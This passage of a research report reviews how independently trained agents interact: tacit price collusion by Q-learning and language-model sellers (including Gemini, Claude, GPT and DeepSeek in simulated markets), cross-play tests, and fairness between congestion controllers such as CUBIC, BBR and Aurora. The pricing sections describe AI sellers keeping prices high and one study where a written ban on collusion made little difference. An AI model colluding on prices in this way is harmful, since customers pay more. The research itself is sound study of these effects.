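Adaptability exposes an agent to exploitation in both accounts, but the exploitation leads to cooperation only in the mixed-pool experiments. The main difference is whether the exploiter also has to adapt. When a flexible agent from Stastny and colleagues meets a stubborn one, it accepts the stubborn agent's terms, and the stubborn agent then has no reason to change. In the mixed pool, two adaptable extorters face each other, and training continues to change both.

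Two separately developed products with frozen policies could therefore remain at the extortion stage. If both kept learning after installation, they might move on to cooperation, but the experiments give little reason to expect this quickly. Training with predictive policy improvement took 30 phases of 20,000 games each. An operator would have to tolerate poor performance in the meantime, and the two firms' learning methods might never lead to cooperation.

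An exploited player can still earn more than it would in a clash. The flexible player in the matrix game earns 1 or 2 instead of 0, and the partner of the invented extorter earns 0.5 instead of 0. An operator responsible for the whole system may be content with this, but the owner of the flexible product has reason to object.

The two experiments also involve different kinds of conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pressure to cooperate can lead to only one cooperative outcome. Shaping a partner's learning can also help in the Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), ordinary language-model learners settled for hunting hare in 90% of runs, and an agent trained to influence its partner's learning could overcome this. But in the game with payoffs of 4, 1 and 2, 2, each side could use the same pressure to hold out for a different outcome.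 Weis and colleagues did not test a bargaining problem, so it is unclear whether mutual extortion would settle or prolong the dispute.

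## Pricing algorithms that meet rivals they did not train with

Customers pay less when sellers fail to cooperate on high prices, whereas nobody outside the game benefits when agents fail to cooperate in Overcooked or the Coin Game. Economists call cooperation on high prices collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers never agreed to it.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could learn to collude tacitly by trial and error, without being instructed to collude or being able to communicate. Those programs had trained together, and other researchers have since tested what happens to prices when each program competes against a rival it did not train with.

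### The pricing game and the collusion index

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, took their market from Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers set prices at the same time in every round. Customers then choose between the two products and buying nothing, and the share who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [ exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products, and μ describes how different the products seem to customers. When μ is lower, a small price cut wins over more customers. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − c) · q₁, where c is the cost of making one unit.

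With a = 2, μ = 0.25 and c = 1, the competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. Putting these two prices into the formula gives the profits below, with the row seller's first.

| | Other charges 1.92 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
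| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but over many rounds sellers can keep the higher price if each responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price.

The collusion index measures how far the sellers have got:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the sellers in the table averaged 0.31 each, the index would be (0.31 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22) = 0.75. The index measures the sellers' profit but not how they earned it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against equating high prices with collusion in the narrow sense, which requires that several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up.

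Each seller used Q-learning and could see only the two prices from the previous round. With 20 possible prices, there were 400 possible price pairs. Each seller's table had an entry for each price it could choose after each pair, or 8,000 entries in all. The sellers began by pricing at random, and the chance of a random price fell to about 2% after a million rounds. Training ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed for 100,000 rounds.

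Eschenbaum and colleagues trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels. The average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. When the researchers forced one seller down to about the competitive price, its partner also cut its price, and then both gradually raised their prices back up.

The results at low cost levels are weaker evidence of collusion than they look. All sellers chose from the same list of prices, and nearly every price on it was above the competitive level for a seller with low costs, so even random pricing earned more than competitive pricing. At the three highest cost levels, random pricing earned less than competitive pricing, but the sellers still reached an index of 0.70 to 0.75.

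### Swapping sellers between training runs

The main experiment is a cross-play test:

1. Train a pair of sellers until both stop changing.
2. Train another pair in the same market with the same settings and a different random seed.
3. Take one seller from each pair, stop them from learning, and start them in the same market from a random pair of previous prices.
4. Record the index over the first 1,000 rounds, and again once their prices have settled.

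Only the rival and the starting prices changed for each seller, but the index fell to about the competitive level on average. It stayed there when the sellers kept playing until their prices settled, so the starting prices do not explain the drop.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also matched sellers that had different costs, and the index fell by 72% on average. Oddly, it fell most when the costs were the same or nearly the same. In the pairs where the index stayed higher, the low-cost seller made most of the profit, so these pairs probably weren't cooperating better.

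The LOLA agents that cooperated across runs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma faced only four situations, while the sellers faced 400. The sellers could therefore develop far more habits that worked only with their training partners.

### Punishments that fit only one rival

Pairs from different runs often settled on the same high price but behaved differently after something disturbed it. A frozen seller always responds to the same two prices in the same way, so Eschenbaum and colleagues could trace where a pair would end up from each of the 400 starting points. One pair returned to its high price from all of them. Another, trained to the same high price, could also get stuck at other prices or in a repeating cycle.

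They then matched a seller from one of these pairs with a seller from the other. The new pair had several possible outcomes and did not return to the price both sellers had charged in training.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that both sellers in one pair answer a price cut by charging 1.50 for a round and then jumping back to 1.90. In another pair, both drop to 1.50 and then climb through 1.70 to 1.90. Either routine returns both partners to 1.90 together. If a seller from the first pair meets one from the second, neither has encountered the other's way of recovering. The first returns to 1.90 while its rival is still at 1.70. It treats 1.70 as a new price cut and drops to 1.50 again, and the rival answers that cut by starting its own routine over.

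### Sellers that see only their own price

To leave less room for such habits, Eschenbaum and colleagues trained new sellers that could observe only their own last price, which reduced the number of situations from 400 to 20. Their index was almost the same with unfamiliar rivals as with their training partners. But it was high only at the higher cost levels; at lower cost levels, it was low with both.

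These sellers also cannot retaliate. A frozen seller that never observes its rival's price is as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the sellers keep learning after the swap, the sellers earned less than they had with frozen policies.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that rival firms would choose the design that Eschenbaum and colleagues found robust. Its sellers estimate demand from noisy sales figures and try slightly different prices to improve the estimate. If every seller ignores its rivals' prices and experiments too little, prices can end up almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels. If sellers keep experimenting, prices converge to the competitive level. A seller that takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one that doesn't, whatever the others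 do, so each firm has a reason to abandon the design. The two studies model demand and learning differently, so this result limits the earlier one without contradicting it.

### Learning again after the swap

A real firm would probably let its pricing program keep learning. Eschenbaum and colleagues also tested this, without new random exploration. Profits started above the competitive level, and collusion had largely returned once the sellers settled again. Even where costs differed, each seller regained 65% to 88% of the extra profit available from collusion.

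The algorithms' slow learning is a problem. Their original training took more than a million rounds every time and over two million on average, and relearning was slow too. A shop that changed its prices every minute would need nearly four years to complete two million rounds, and one that changed them every hour would need more than two centuries.

Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should pay more attention to how firms design their algorithms. Rivals that never exchange prices could still agree, or reach a common understanding, on what their algorithms observe and how they learn.

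Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, tested how much collusion between pricing algorithms depends on an understanding between their designers. They modelled a game in which two designers each set the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of a Q-learning seller. Each setting had ten possible values, giving 1,000 designs per seller and a million combinations, and they simulated every combination 40 times. When each designer chose the best response to the other's choice, both ended up with the same settings, and prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The most collusive combinations gave the two sellers different settings, which the designers would have had to choose jointly.

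Both experiments may be weak evidence about the software that shops use today. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. The method also seems unusually prone to collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tabular Q-learning led to collusion in every market model tested, while methods based on neural networks sometimes led to competition.

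### Language models with unequal patience, data or methods

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. It reads a description of its task and a record of past prices, then outputs its next price. Two such sellers have not trained against each other, although two copies of the same model may well reason similarly.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked which differences between sellers get in the way of collusion. They started with a model in which each seller charges a high price until someone detects a price cut, after which both charge the competitive price forever. Let D be the profit from cutting the price alone, C the profit when both keep it high, and N the competitive profit. A seller keeps its price high only if its discount factor δ, the weight it gives to the next round's profit, satisfies

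δ ≥ (D − C) / [ (D − C) + ρ · (C − N) ]

where ρ is the chance that its rival detects a cut. With the profits from the table above (D = 0.37, C = 0.34 and N = 0.22), δ must be at least 0.2 if the rival notices every cut. If the rival notices only one in ten, the threshold is about 0.71. Both sellers have to meet the condition, so one impatient seller is enough to end collusion, and a seller that can't observe prices tempts its rival to cut.

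The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in the market described above. Each seller's prompt included its costs and a discount factor (0.95 for patient sellers, 0 for impatient ones) but not the demand formula. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Lift over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% |
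| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient model and a frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |

The monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price, and two patient models achieved roughly three quarters of that increase. Two impatient models charged the competitive price. Unequal patience and unequal data each reduced the increase, as the theory predicts, but neither eliminated it. In the unequal-data experiment, the seller that could see its rival's prices first tried raising its own, then began undercutting the rival when it didn't follow.

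The difference in size between the two models had almost no effect on the final price, though it more than doubled the time they took to settle on it. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one came to follow it. Both models belong to the same family, so this pairing is only a weak test of how they price against unfamiliar rivals.

Keppo and colleagues first trained Q-learners in pairs until they settled, then matched each with a language model it had not trained with. None of these mixed pairs reached stable prices within 1,000 rounds. The language model would hold a price such as 1.59 to encourage stability, the Q-learner would keep jumping between prices, and the language model would eventually cut its own price. Because prices did not settle, the two Q-learning rows give the lower of the two prices in the last round, which makes them look slightly worse beside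 the other rows.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the breakdown to incompatible types of algorithm and suggest that regulators could encourage diversity. Their experiment can't establish that cause, because the policy swap showed that a frozen Q-learner also fails to collude with another Q-learner it did not train with. The 2% lift could come entirely from separating the Q-learner from its training partner. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing a language model and an unfamiliar Q-learner as rivals for the same trained seller.

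A smaller repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced much higher prices. The lift was 57% for two patient sellers, 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal data. Differences between the sellers again lowered prices, but all three averages were above the monopoly price, which is what a profit-maximising cartel would charge.

Instructing GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion also lowered prices sharply, to about the cost of production in most pairings and to just below the competitive level when the sellers had unequal data. Such an instruction may not work everywhere. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference among language models that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Public rules with enforced penalties cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%.

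### Four companies' models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, varied the companies behind the models and kept everything else the same. Four sellers competed in each market, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. Each seller received the same instruction to maximise long-run profit, along with a record of the last 20 rounds. Lee tested every possible market with four copies of one model or two copies each of two models, plus one market with all four models. Each market had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

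With four sellers, the competitive price in this game is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
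| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. But mixed markets varied widely. Gemini and Claude together colluded more than either did in a single-model market, while the market with all four models was close to competitive. According to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

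Prices depended more on which models were present than on how many kinds there were. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude mostly stopped reacting. Late in a run, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. Prices therefore tended to stay where the opening phase left them, which was higher if Gemini was in the market. In a market of Claude and DeepSeek, prices started lower, and DeepSeek's frequent early cuts pulled them down further.

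These patterns appear across markets and are only weak evidence about any one market. After a correction for testing seven mixtures at once, only the fall in the four-model market remained statistically significant, and only on one of the two tests. The effect of mixing Gemini and GPT changed sign between the first ten runs and the last ten.

The evidence on stability is stronger. Of the 120 runs without GPT, 102 settled, compared with 11 of the 100 runs with it. GPT sellers kept moving a little towards their rivals' prices and the rivals reacted, which kept prices moving. Lee concludes that the least stable participant determines whether a market settles. The results fit that conclusion, but the evidence comes from a single unstable model, since GPT was the only one of the four that never settled by itself.

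The models that pushed prices up profited less than rivals that priced slightly below them. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That difference was enough to give DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini, which rarely retaliated. A regulator looking for the firm that gained most would therefore find one that had priced just below the leader.

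Customers did not always gain when cooperation failed. In the four-model market, they did nearly as well as under full competition. In the GPT-only market, prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, which pushed the index below zero. Sellers earned less than they would have by competing, and customers were worse off than under a monopoly. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this in their notes as stable cooperation, although they earned less than half the competitive profit.

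### Why unfamiliar rivals ended collusion in one experiment and not another

The Q-learners in the policy swap learned their strategies from scratch in each training run, and a new random seed produced different ones. A language model brings the same tendencies to every market, as Gemini's opening price shows. It also reads the price history and can adjust to a rival during the game, whereas a frozen Q-table can respond only in ways it has already learned. Language-model sellers were not trained with a particular partner, so meeting an unfamiliar rival does not by itself put them at a disadvantage. Whether prices stay high depends on whether the rival's tendencies support a high price.

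Keppo and colleagues mostly gave their sellers different goals or information. These differences change how much a seller could gain from cutting its price, or whether its rival would find out. Lee gave all sellers the same goal and information and changed only the model. The headline findings appear to conflict, but in both studies a difference in the model alone did not reliably end collusion.

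The number of sellers also complicates the comparison. Keppo and colleagues found that four patient models charged 1.63, which they report as 11% above the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. Lee calculated a four-seller competitive price of 1.33 from the same demand formula, which makes the increase about 23%. Four sellers still closed less of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices than two did, but they colluded more than the published figure implies.

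Even sellers with the same model can use it differently. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Models that read the full price record and set a new price every round could keep prices high against sellers of the same kind. When the models instead read summaries of past results and set a range of prices, each with a probability, every 25 rounds, their pricing became more competitive.

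Bichler and colleagues also matched sellers with different set-ups. In some of these markets, one model posted a high price and the other regularly undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost. High prices can therefore last without either seller having learned the other's habits or agreed on a common price. They conclude that auditors need to inspect more than a firm's model and prompt, because the rest of the set-up also affects prices.

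### Petrol stations and electricity bids

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Both Lee and Keppo et al. report that Assad et al. (2024) found that, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

This pattern fits the idea that collusion needs a suitable partner, and Keppo and colleagues suggest that similar algorithms may be necessary. But adoption by both stations does not show that their programs were alike. They could have bought the same product, or different products that learned to coordinate while in use. Faster reactions to each other's prices might also explain the pattern. The finding is still a reason not to treat the policy-swap result as a guarantee that real pricing software will compete.

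Electricity generators also face the same few rivals repeatedly. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generators that learned how much to ask for their power on a small grid. The bidders trained together, and the part of the program that judged their choices during training could use market information from all four, which rival firms would not normally share. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not match bidders from separate runs, so their experiment shows what bidders can learn when trained together but not how they would bid against rivals they did not train with.

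Three of the 18 simulated markets were examined in detail, chosen partly because bids there were high and stable. In two of them, the other generators responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own bids for a while and then raising them again. The Q-learning sellers had shown the same pattern of punishing a cut and then returning to higher prices with their training partners. In the third market, prices were high but no generator punished the cut.

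Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then trained the bidders again with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profit. The punishments disappeared, but bids did not systematically fall. The likely reason is that power lines have limited capacity, so some generators face little competition at their location and can charge more without anyone's cooperation. Swapping bidders between training runs might well undo the punishments, as it did for the Q-learning sellers, but it would not relieve congested power lines, so customers would still pay the higher prices that congestion allows.

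## Internet congestion control by different senders on one link

Hardly anyone benefits when Internet senders fail to cooperate, whereas customers benefit when pricing programs fail to. Every computer that sends a file or a film runs a congestion controller, software that decides how fast to send. Different companies choose different controllers, and their data often passes through the same link, such as the line into a house.

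### Why a shared link is a social dilemma

Data travels in packets. If packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, they wait in a buffer, a block of memory in the router ahead of the link. Once the buffer is full, the router drops whatever arrives next. A sender's only information about the buffer and the other senders comes from which packets the receiver has acknowledged and how long each acknowledgement took.

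Suppose two senders share a link of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) with a buffer of 4 megabits. If each sends at 50 Mbps, no packets wait in the buffer. If one speeds up to 60 Mbps, the buffer fills in 0.4 seconds. From then on, packets wait an extra 40 milliseconds, and the router also drops about one in eleven. If the losses fall evenly, the faster sender gets 54.5 Mbps through and the other gets 45.5 Mbps. The slower sender can recover its 50 Mbps by also sending at 60 Mbps. Both then get the same throughput as at the start, but with longer delays and one packet in six lost.

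This is a social dilemma, because each sender gains by speeding up, no matter what the other does. On a larger network the damage can spread, since senders resend lost packets and links use capacity on data that a later router drops. In the worst case, called congestion collapse, little useful data gets through.

### How CUBIC and BBR set their speed

CUBIC responds to lost packets. It limits how much data can be in flight, meaning sent but not yet acknowledged, and this limit is called the congestion window. After a loss, CUBIC cuts the window to 0.7 of its size and then lets it grow again along a cubic curve:

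W(t) = 0.4 · (t − K)³ + W_max

W_max is the window just before the loss, t is the number of seconds since the loss, and K is the time the window takes to return to W_max. If W_max is 100 packets, the window drops to 70, climbs quickly, levels off near 100 after about 4.2 seconds, and then grows faster and faster until the next loss. CUBIC therefore keeps filling the buffer until it overflows.

Sangtae Ha, Injong Rhee and Lisong Xu published CUBIC in 2008. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, the Internet standard by Xu, Ha and colleagues that defines CUBIC, reports that Linux, Windows and Apple systems have all made it their default.

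Google introduced BBR in 2016. The name stands for "bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip propagation time", the two quantities it estimates. Multiplied together, they give the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that keeps the link busy with no queue. A 100 Mbps link with a round trip of 40 milliseconds has a BDP of 4 megabits, the size of the buffer in the example. The first version of BBR works as follows:

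1. For one round trip, it sends at 1.25 times its estimate of the available bandwidth. If data arrives faster than before, it raises the estimate.
2. For the next round trip, it sends at 0.75 times the estimate, to clear any queue it has just caused.
3. For six round trips, it sends at the estimated rate, and then the cycle starts again.
4. If it has seen no shorter round trip for ten seconds, it cuts its data in flight to four packets for a fifth of a second. This should empty the queue and reveal the delay of the bare path.
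5. Throughout, it keeps at most two estimated BDPs in flight.

Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) report in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* that YouTube, Dropbox and Spotify adopted BBR, mostly for its higher throughput, and that by late 2019 it probably carried more than 40% of the Internet's downstream traffic. Google (2024) reports using the third version, BBRv3, for all public traffic from Google.com and YouTube that runs over TCP, the Internet's main protocol for reliable delivery.

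### What happens when CUBIC and BBR share a link

The result depends heavily on the size of the buffer. If it holds less than one bandwidth-delay product (BDP), BBR's periodic bursts overflow it. Both controllers lose packets, but only CUBIC slows down much, because the first version of BBR largely ignores loss. BBR then takes the capacity CUBIC has freed, and each new burst repeats the process until CUBIC has almost no bandwidth.

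In a larger buffer, BBR's limit on data in flight starts to restrain it, while CUBIC keeps adding packets to the queue. Mishra and colleagues derived each algorithm's share of the link for long transfers with equal round-trip times. In their model, s is BBR's share, B is the buffer size, and q is the queue that CUBIC leaves after cutting its window, with B and q measured in bandwidth-delay products (BDPs).

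BBR cannot see the bare path while CUBIC's packets are in the queue, so its estimate of the shortest round trip includes q. Its limit of two estimated BDPs then stretches the actual round trip to twice that estimate, which makes the average queue 1 + 2q. Treating the buffer as full on average gives q = (B − 1)/2. Since CUBIC cuts its window to 0.7 of its former size,

q + q/(q + sB) = 0.7 · (1 − s) · (B + 1)

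The left side of the equation is CUBIC's data in the queue and on the wire after the cut, and the right side is 0.7 times its window before the cut. When one CUBIC flow and one BBR flow (each a single stream of data) share the link, the equation predicts that BBR gets about 63% of it with a buffer of 2 BDPs, 41% with 5, 34% with 10 and 30% with 30. In Mishra and colleagues' tests on 50 and 100 Mbps links, the model predicted BBR's throughput to within 5% over a large range of buffer sizes.

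### Why the shares keep swinging

An average share can hide large swings. In *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) explain how the two controllers can push each other back and forth:

1. BBR cuts its data in flight to measure the bare path, but CUBIC doesn't. If CUBIC's window is large at that moment, its packets stay in the queue.
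2. BBR therefore overestimates the shortest round trip. In one experiment, the estimate was about 34% too high.
3. The higher estimate raises BBR's limit on data in flight, so BBR sends more. The buffer overflows and CUBIC shrinks its window.
4. Ten seconds later, BBR measures again. CUBIC's window is now small, the queue empties, and BBR gets a correct, lower estimate.
5. BBR sends less, CUBIC's window grows, and eventually another measurement comes out too high.

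A large CUBIC window at one measurement thus leads to a smaller one at the next. Scherrer and colleagues proved that the system has exactly one balance point, which is unstable if this effect is strong enough. Suppose CUBIC's window is 10 packets above its balance point. If the deviation changes sign and is multiplied by 0.5 at each measurement, the window is next 5 packets too small, then 2.5 too large, and it settles. If the factor is 1.5, the window is 15 packets too small, then 22.5 too large, and the shares keep swinging. The proof covers one flow of each kind, for which the threshold between stability and instability is a factor of 1.

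Engineers can use this result to predict which links will have the problem. High capacity, long delays and large buffers each make swings more likely, and the predicted boundary closely matched simulations. Averages were also poor guides. In an experiment with ten flows, BBR's advantage was greatest in the mixes where the shares swung. A short download that starts while BBR is at its peak may finish before CUBIC recovers.

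BBR flows don't have this problem with each other, because they end up measuring the path at the same time, when the queue empties and they can all measure the true delay. In this report's terms, emptying the queue together is a convention that CUBIC does not follow. BBR's designers knew that it would share links with flows that don't follow it. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), the current draft specification, describes the higher estimate as what BBR needs for full throughput beside CUBIC. The estimate that keeps BBR from being crowded out therefore also causes the swings.

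Scherrer and colleagues tried averaging BBR's estimates over several measurements. This reduced the swings but didn't end them, and it would slow BBR's response to real changes in the path. BBRv2 limits data in flight more tightly, which stopped the swings, but it got less than its fair share of the link in most mixes of senders. BBRv3 is also stable but takes more than its fair share. So two controllers can reach a steady state that still favours one of them.

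### Would every sender switch to BBR?

If BBR gets more data through, every website has a reason to adopt it. Mishra and colleagues treated the choice as a game in which each sender picks CUBIC or BBR to maximise its throughput. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a mix in which no sender would gain by switching alone.

When a few BBR flows share a link with many CUBIC flows, each BBR flow gets more than an equal share of the bandwidth. As more senders switch to BBR, its total share grows more slowly than the number of BBR flows, so each flow's advantage shrinks. If the advantage reaches zero before everyone has switched, the mix is stable, because a sender that switched in either direction would get less bandwidth than it had. If the advantage never reaches zero, everyone ends up using BBR.

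In the simplest version of the model, BBR's total share does not depend on how many flows use it, so at equilibrium the fraction of flows using BBR equals that share. If CUBIC's flows back off one at a time instead of together, they leave a larger queue, which raises BBR's estimate of the shortest round-trip time and therefore BBR's share. The table gives the model's two extremes for 50 flows.

| Buffer | CUBIC flows at equilibrium if they back off together | If they back off one at a time |
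|---|---|---|
| 2 BDPs | 19 | 13 |
| 5 BDPs | 30 | 20 |
| 10 BDPs | 33 | 23 |
| 30 BDPs | 35 | 24 |

To test the prediction, Mishra and colleagues ran 50 flows over links of 50 and 100 Mbps, with three round-trip times and buffers from 0.5 to 50 BDPs. They tried all 51 ways of dividing the flows between CUBIC and BBR, ten times each, and checked which divisions were equilibria, where no flow would gain by switching. The equilibria fell within the predicted range except in very deep buffers. Their locations varied between trials because switching makes little difference near the balance point.

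Another test ran 30 flows with round trips of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds. Stable mixes still existed, and the flows that kept CUBIC were always those with the shortest round trips.

The prediction is less secure for the Internet as a whole. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper started by Taht (2022), Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, pointed out that the prediction covers only the steady behaviour of large transfers, while much traffic consists of short ones such as web pages. The ten-flow experiment by Scherrer and colleagues is another reason for caution. With a buffer of 1.5 BDPs, BBR flows consistently took more than their share, and if that holds for every mix, all senders on such a link would have reason to switch to BBR. The table's figures also describe BBR's first version, which Google has since replaced for its public TCP traffic.

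### Why a controller trained alone misreads competition

CUBIC and BBR follow rules that engineers wrote. Aurora, which Nathan Jay and colleagues introduced in 2019, learned its rule by reinforcement learning on simulated links with no other senders. Its reward rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. *Fair-Aurora*, a student project by Mbrice and Liu (2026), retrained Aurora and found that the retrained version used 93.8% of a link whose capacity kept changing, compared with 65.5% for CUBIC.

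On a private link, a queue builds up only if the controller sends too fast or the capacity drops, and slowing down always clears it. On a shared link, delay can also rise because another sender has sped up. If the controller then slows down, the other sender may take the freed capacity, so the controller loses throughput and the queue remains. Mbrice and Liu explain that a controller that never encountered this pattern in training responds as if it were alone on the link. One flow may then keep its rate while another slows down, and the imbalance persists.

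### Measuring fairness with Jain's index

Jain's fairness index turns the throughputs x₁ to x_N of N flows into one number:

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / [ N · (x₁² + … + x_N²) ]

Jain's fairness index is 1 when all flows get equal shares. If two flows get 80 and 20, the index is 100² / [2 × (6,400 + 400)] = 10,000 / 13,600, or about 0.74. The index falls to its minimum of 1/N when one of N flows gets everything, so the minimum is 0.5 with two flows and about 0.33 with three.

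Mbrice and Liu overlook this limit when they describe an earlier study of Aurora. They write that the index dropped below 0.5 when a second flow joined a first, meaning that the first had more than twice the second's bandwidth. Two flows can't produce an index below 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.9. The figure may come from a test with more flows, or it may be the smaller throughput divided by the larger, which falls below 0.5 when one flow has more than twice the other's bandwidth.

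### Learned controllers with copies and with CUBIC

In Mbrice and Liu's simulator, two Aurora flows had an average fairness index of 0.90, although one started before the other. When Aurora shared the link with CUBIC, the index fell to 0.62 and Aurora got 9.5 times as much data through as CUBIC, an imbalance that testing Aurora only against itself would not have shown.

CUBIC lost less throughput to the other flow than that ratio suggests. Mbrice and Liu also measured harm, the fraction of CUBIC's solo throughput that it loses when the other flow is present, and it averaged 24%. CUBIC must therefore have done poorly on these links even by itself, probably because some of them drop packets at random and CUBIC responds by slowing down as if the link were full.

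They then tried to make Aurora fairer. One version was penalized for exceeding its estimated fair share. They chose the size of the penalty by testing against ordinary Aurora, where the index was 0.88, but against CUBIC the imbalance grew from 9.5 to 13 times. Another version, given four times the usual penalty for lost packets, reduced the imbalance to 5.2 times and the harm to 12%. Neither version exceeded the index of 0.90 for two unmodified Auroras. Each result comes from a single training run in a simple simulator, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a remedy tuned with one partner increased the imbalance with another.

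*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) reports a broader comparison, using working software on emulated networks. Three of the controllers tested use reinforcement learning. Orca adjusts the window of an underlying CUBIC controller, Sage learned from recordings of existing controllers, and Astraea was trained with several agents at once and a reward for fairness. Vivace instead keeps trying slightly different sending rates and moves towards whichever works better. The table summarises tests of two flows with equal round-trip times on a 100 Mbps link.

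| Controller | With a copy of itself | With CUBIC, buffer of 0.2 BDP | With CUBIC, 1 BDP | With CUBIC, 4 BDPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orca** | Very uneven at 1 BDP, better at 0.2 and 4 | Orca dominates | Depends on which starts first | CUBIC usually gets more |
| **Sage** | Mostly fair | Sage gets more, with wide variation | CUBIC gets most | CUBIC gets most |
| **Astraea** | Fair within its training range | Closest to fair | CUBIC gets more | CUBIC often dominates |
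| **Vivace** | Fair | CUBIC gets more | CUBIC gets more | CUBIC gets more |
| **BBRv3** | Fair at 0.2 and 1 BDP, uneven at 4 | BBRv3 dominates | BBRv3 dominates | Fairer, especially with long delays |

Astraea is the clearest example of how little a controller's fairness to copies of itself reveals about how it will interact with other controllers. Two Astraea flows shared a link well even when their round-trip times differed, but Astraea lost bandwidth to CUBIC when buffers were larger. Astraea's reward penalises delay, so it slows down as CUBIC fills the queue, and CUBIC takes the freed bandwidth. Prosocial agents in Melting Pot similarly lost out to aggressive, unfamiliar agents, although CUBIC was not designed to exploit other senders.

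Mazilu and colleagues also noticed that Astraea's published code turns on fair queuing, in which the router itself divides the link's capacity between flows. The near-perfect sharing reported earlier for Astraea may therefore be partly due to the router.

With a buffer of 1 BDP and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, Orca's share of the link depended on which sender started first. If Orca started first, it measured the empty link and then dominated CUBIC. If CUBIC started first, Orca never measured the link's true delay or capacity, behaved more cautiously, and got a fair share. A developer who tested only with CUBIC starting first would have judged the two compatible.

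Sage's training rewarded sharing fairly with CUBIC, but this fairness did not carry over reliably to other settings either. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced the fair result its developers published for one setting, then found that Sage gave up most of the link in many others. It became more aggressive against larger groups of CUBIC flows.

### What the rules require and whom they bind

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, has guidelines for new congestion controllers. The present version is RFC 9743, by Duke and Fairhurst (2025), in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*. It separates tests of a controller with its own kind from tests with other controllers, and on coexistence it includes these requirements:

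- The evaluation must cover competition with the standard controllers, including CUBIC, and should consider widely used non-standard ones.
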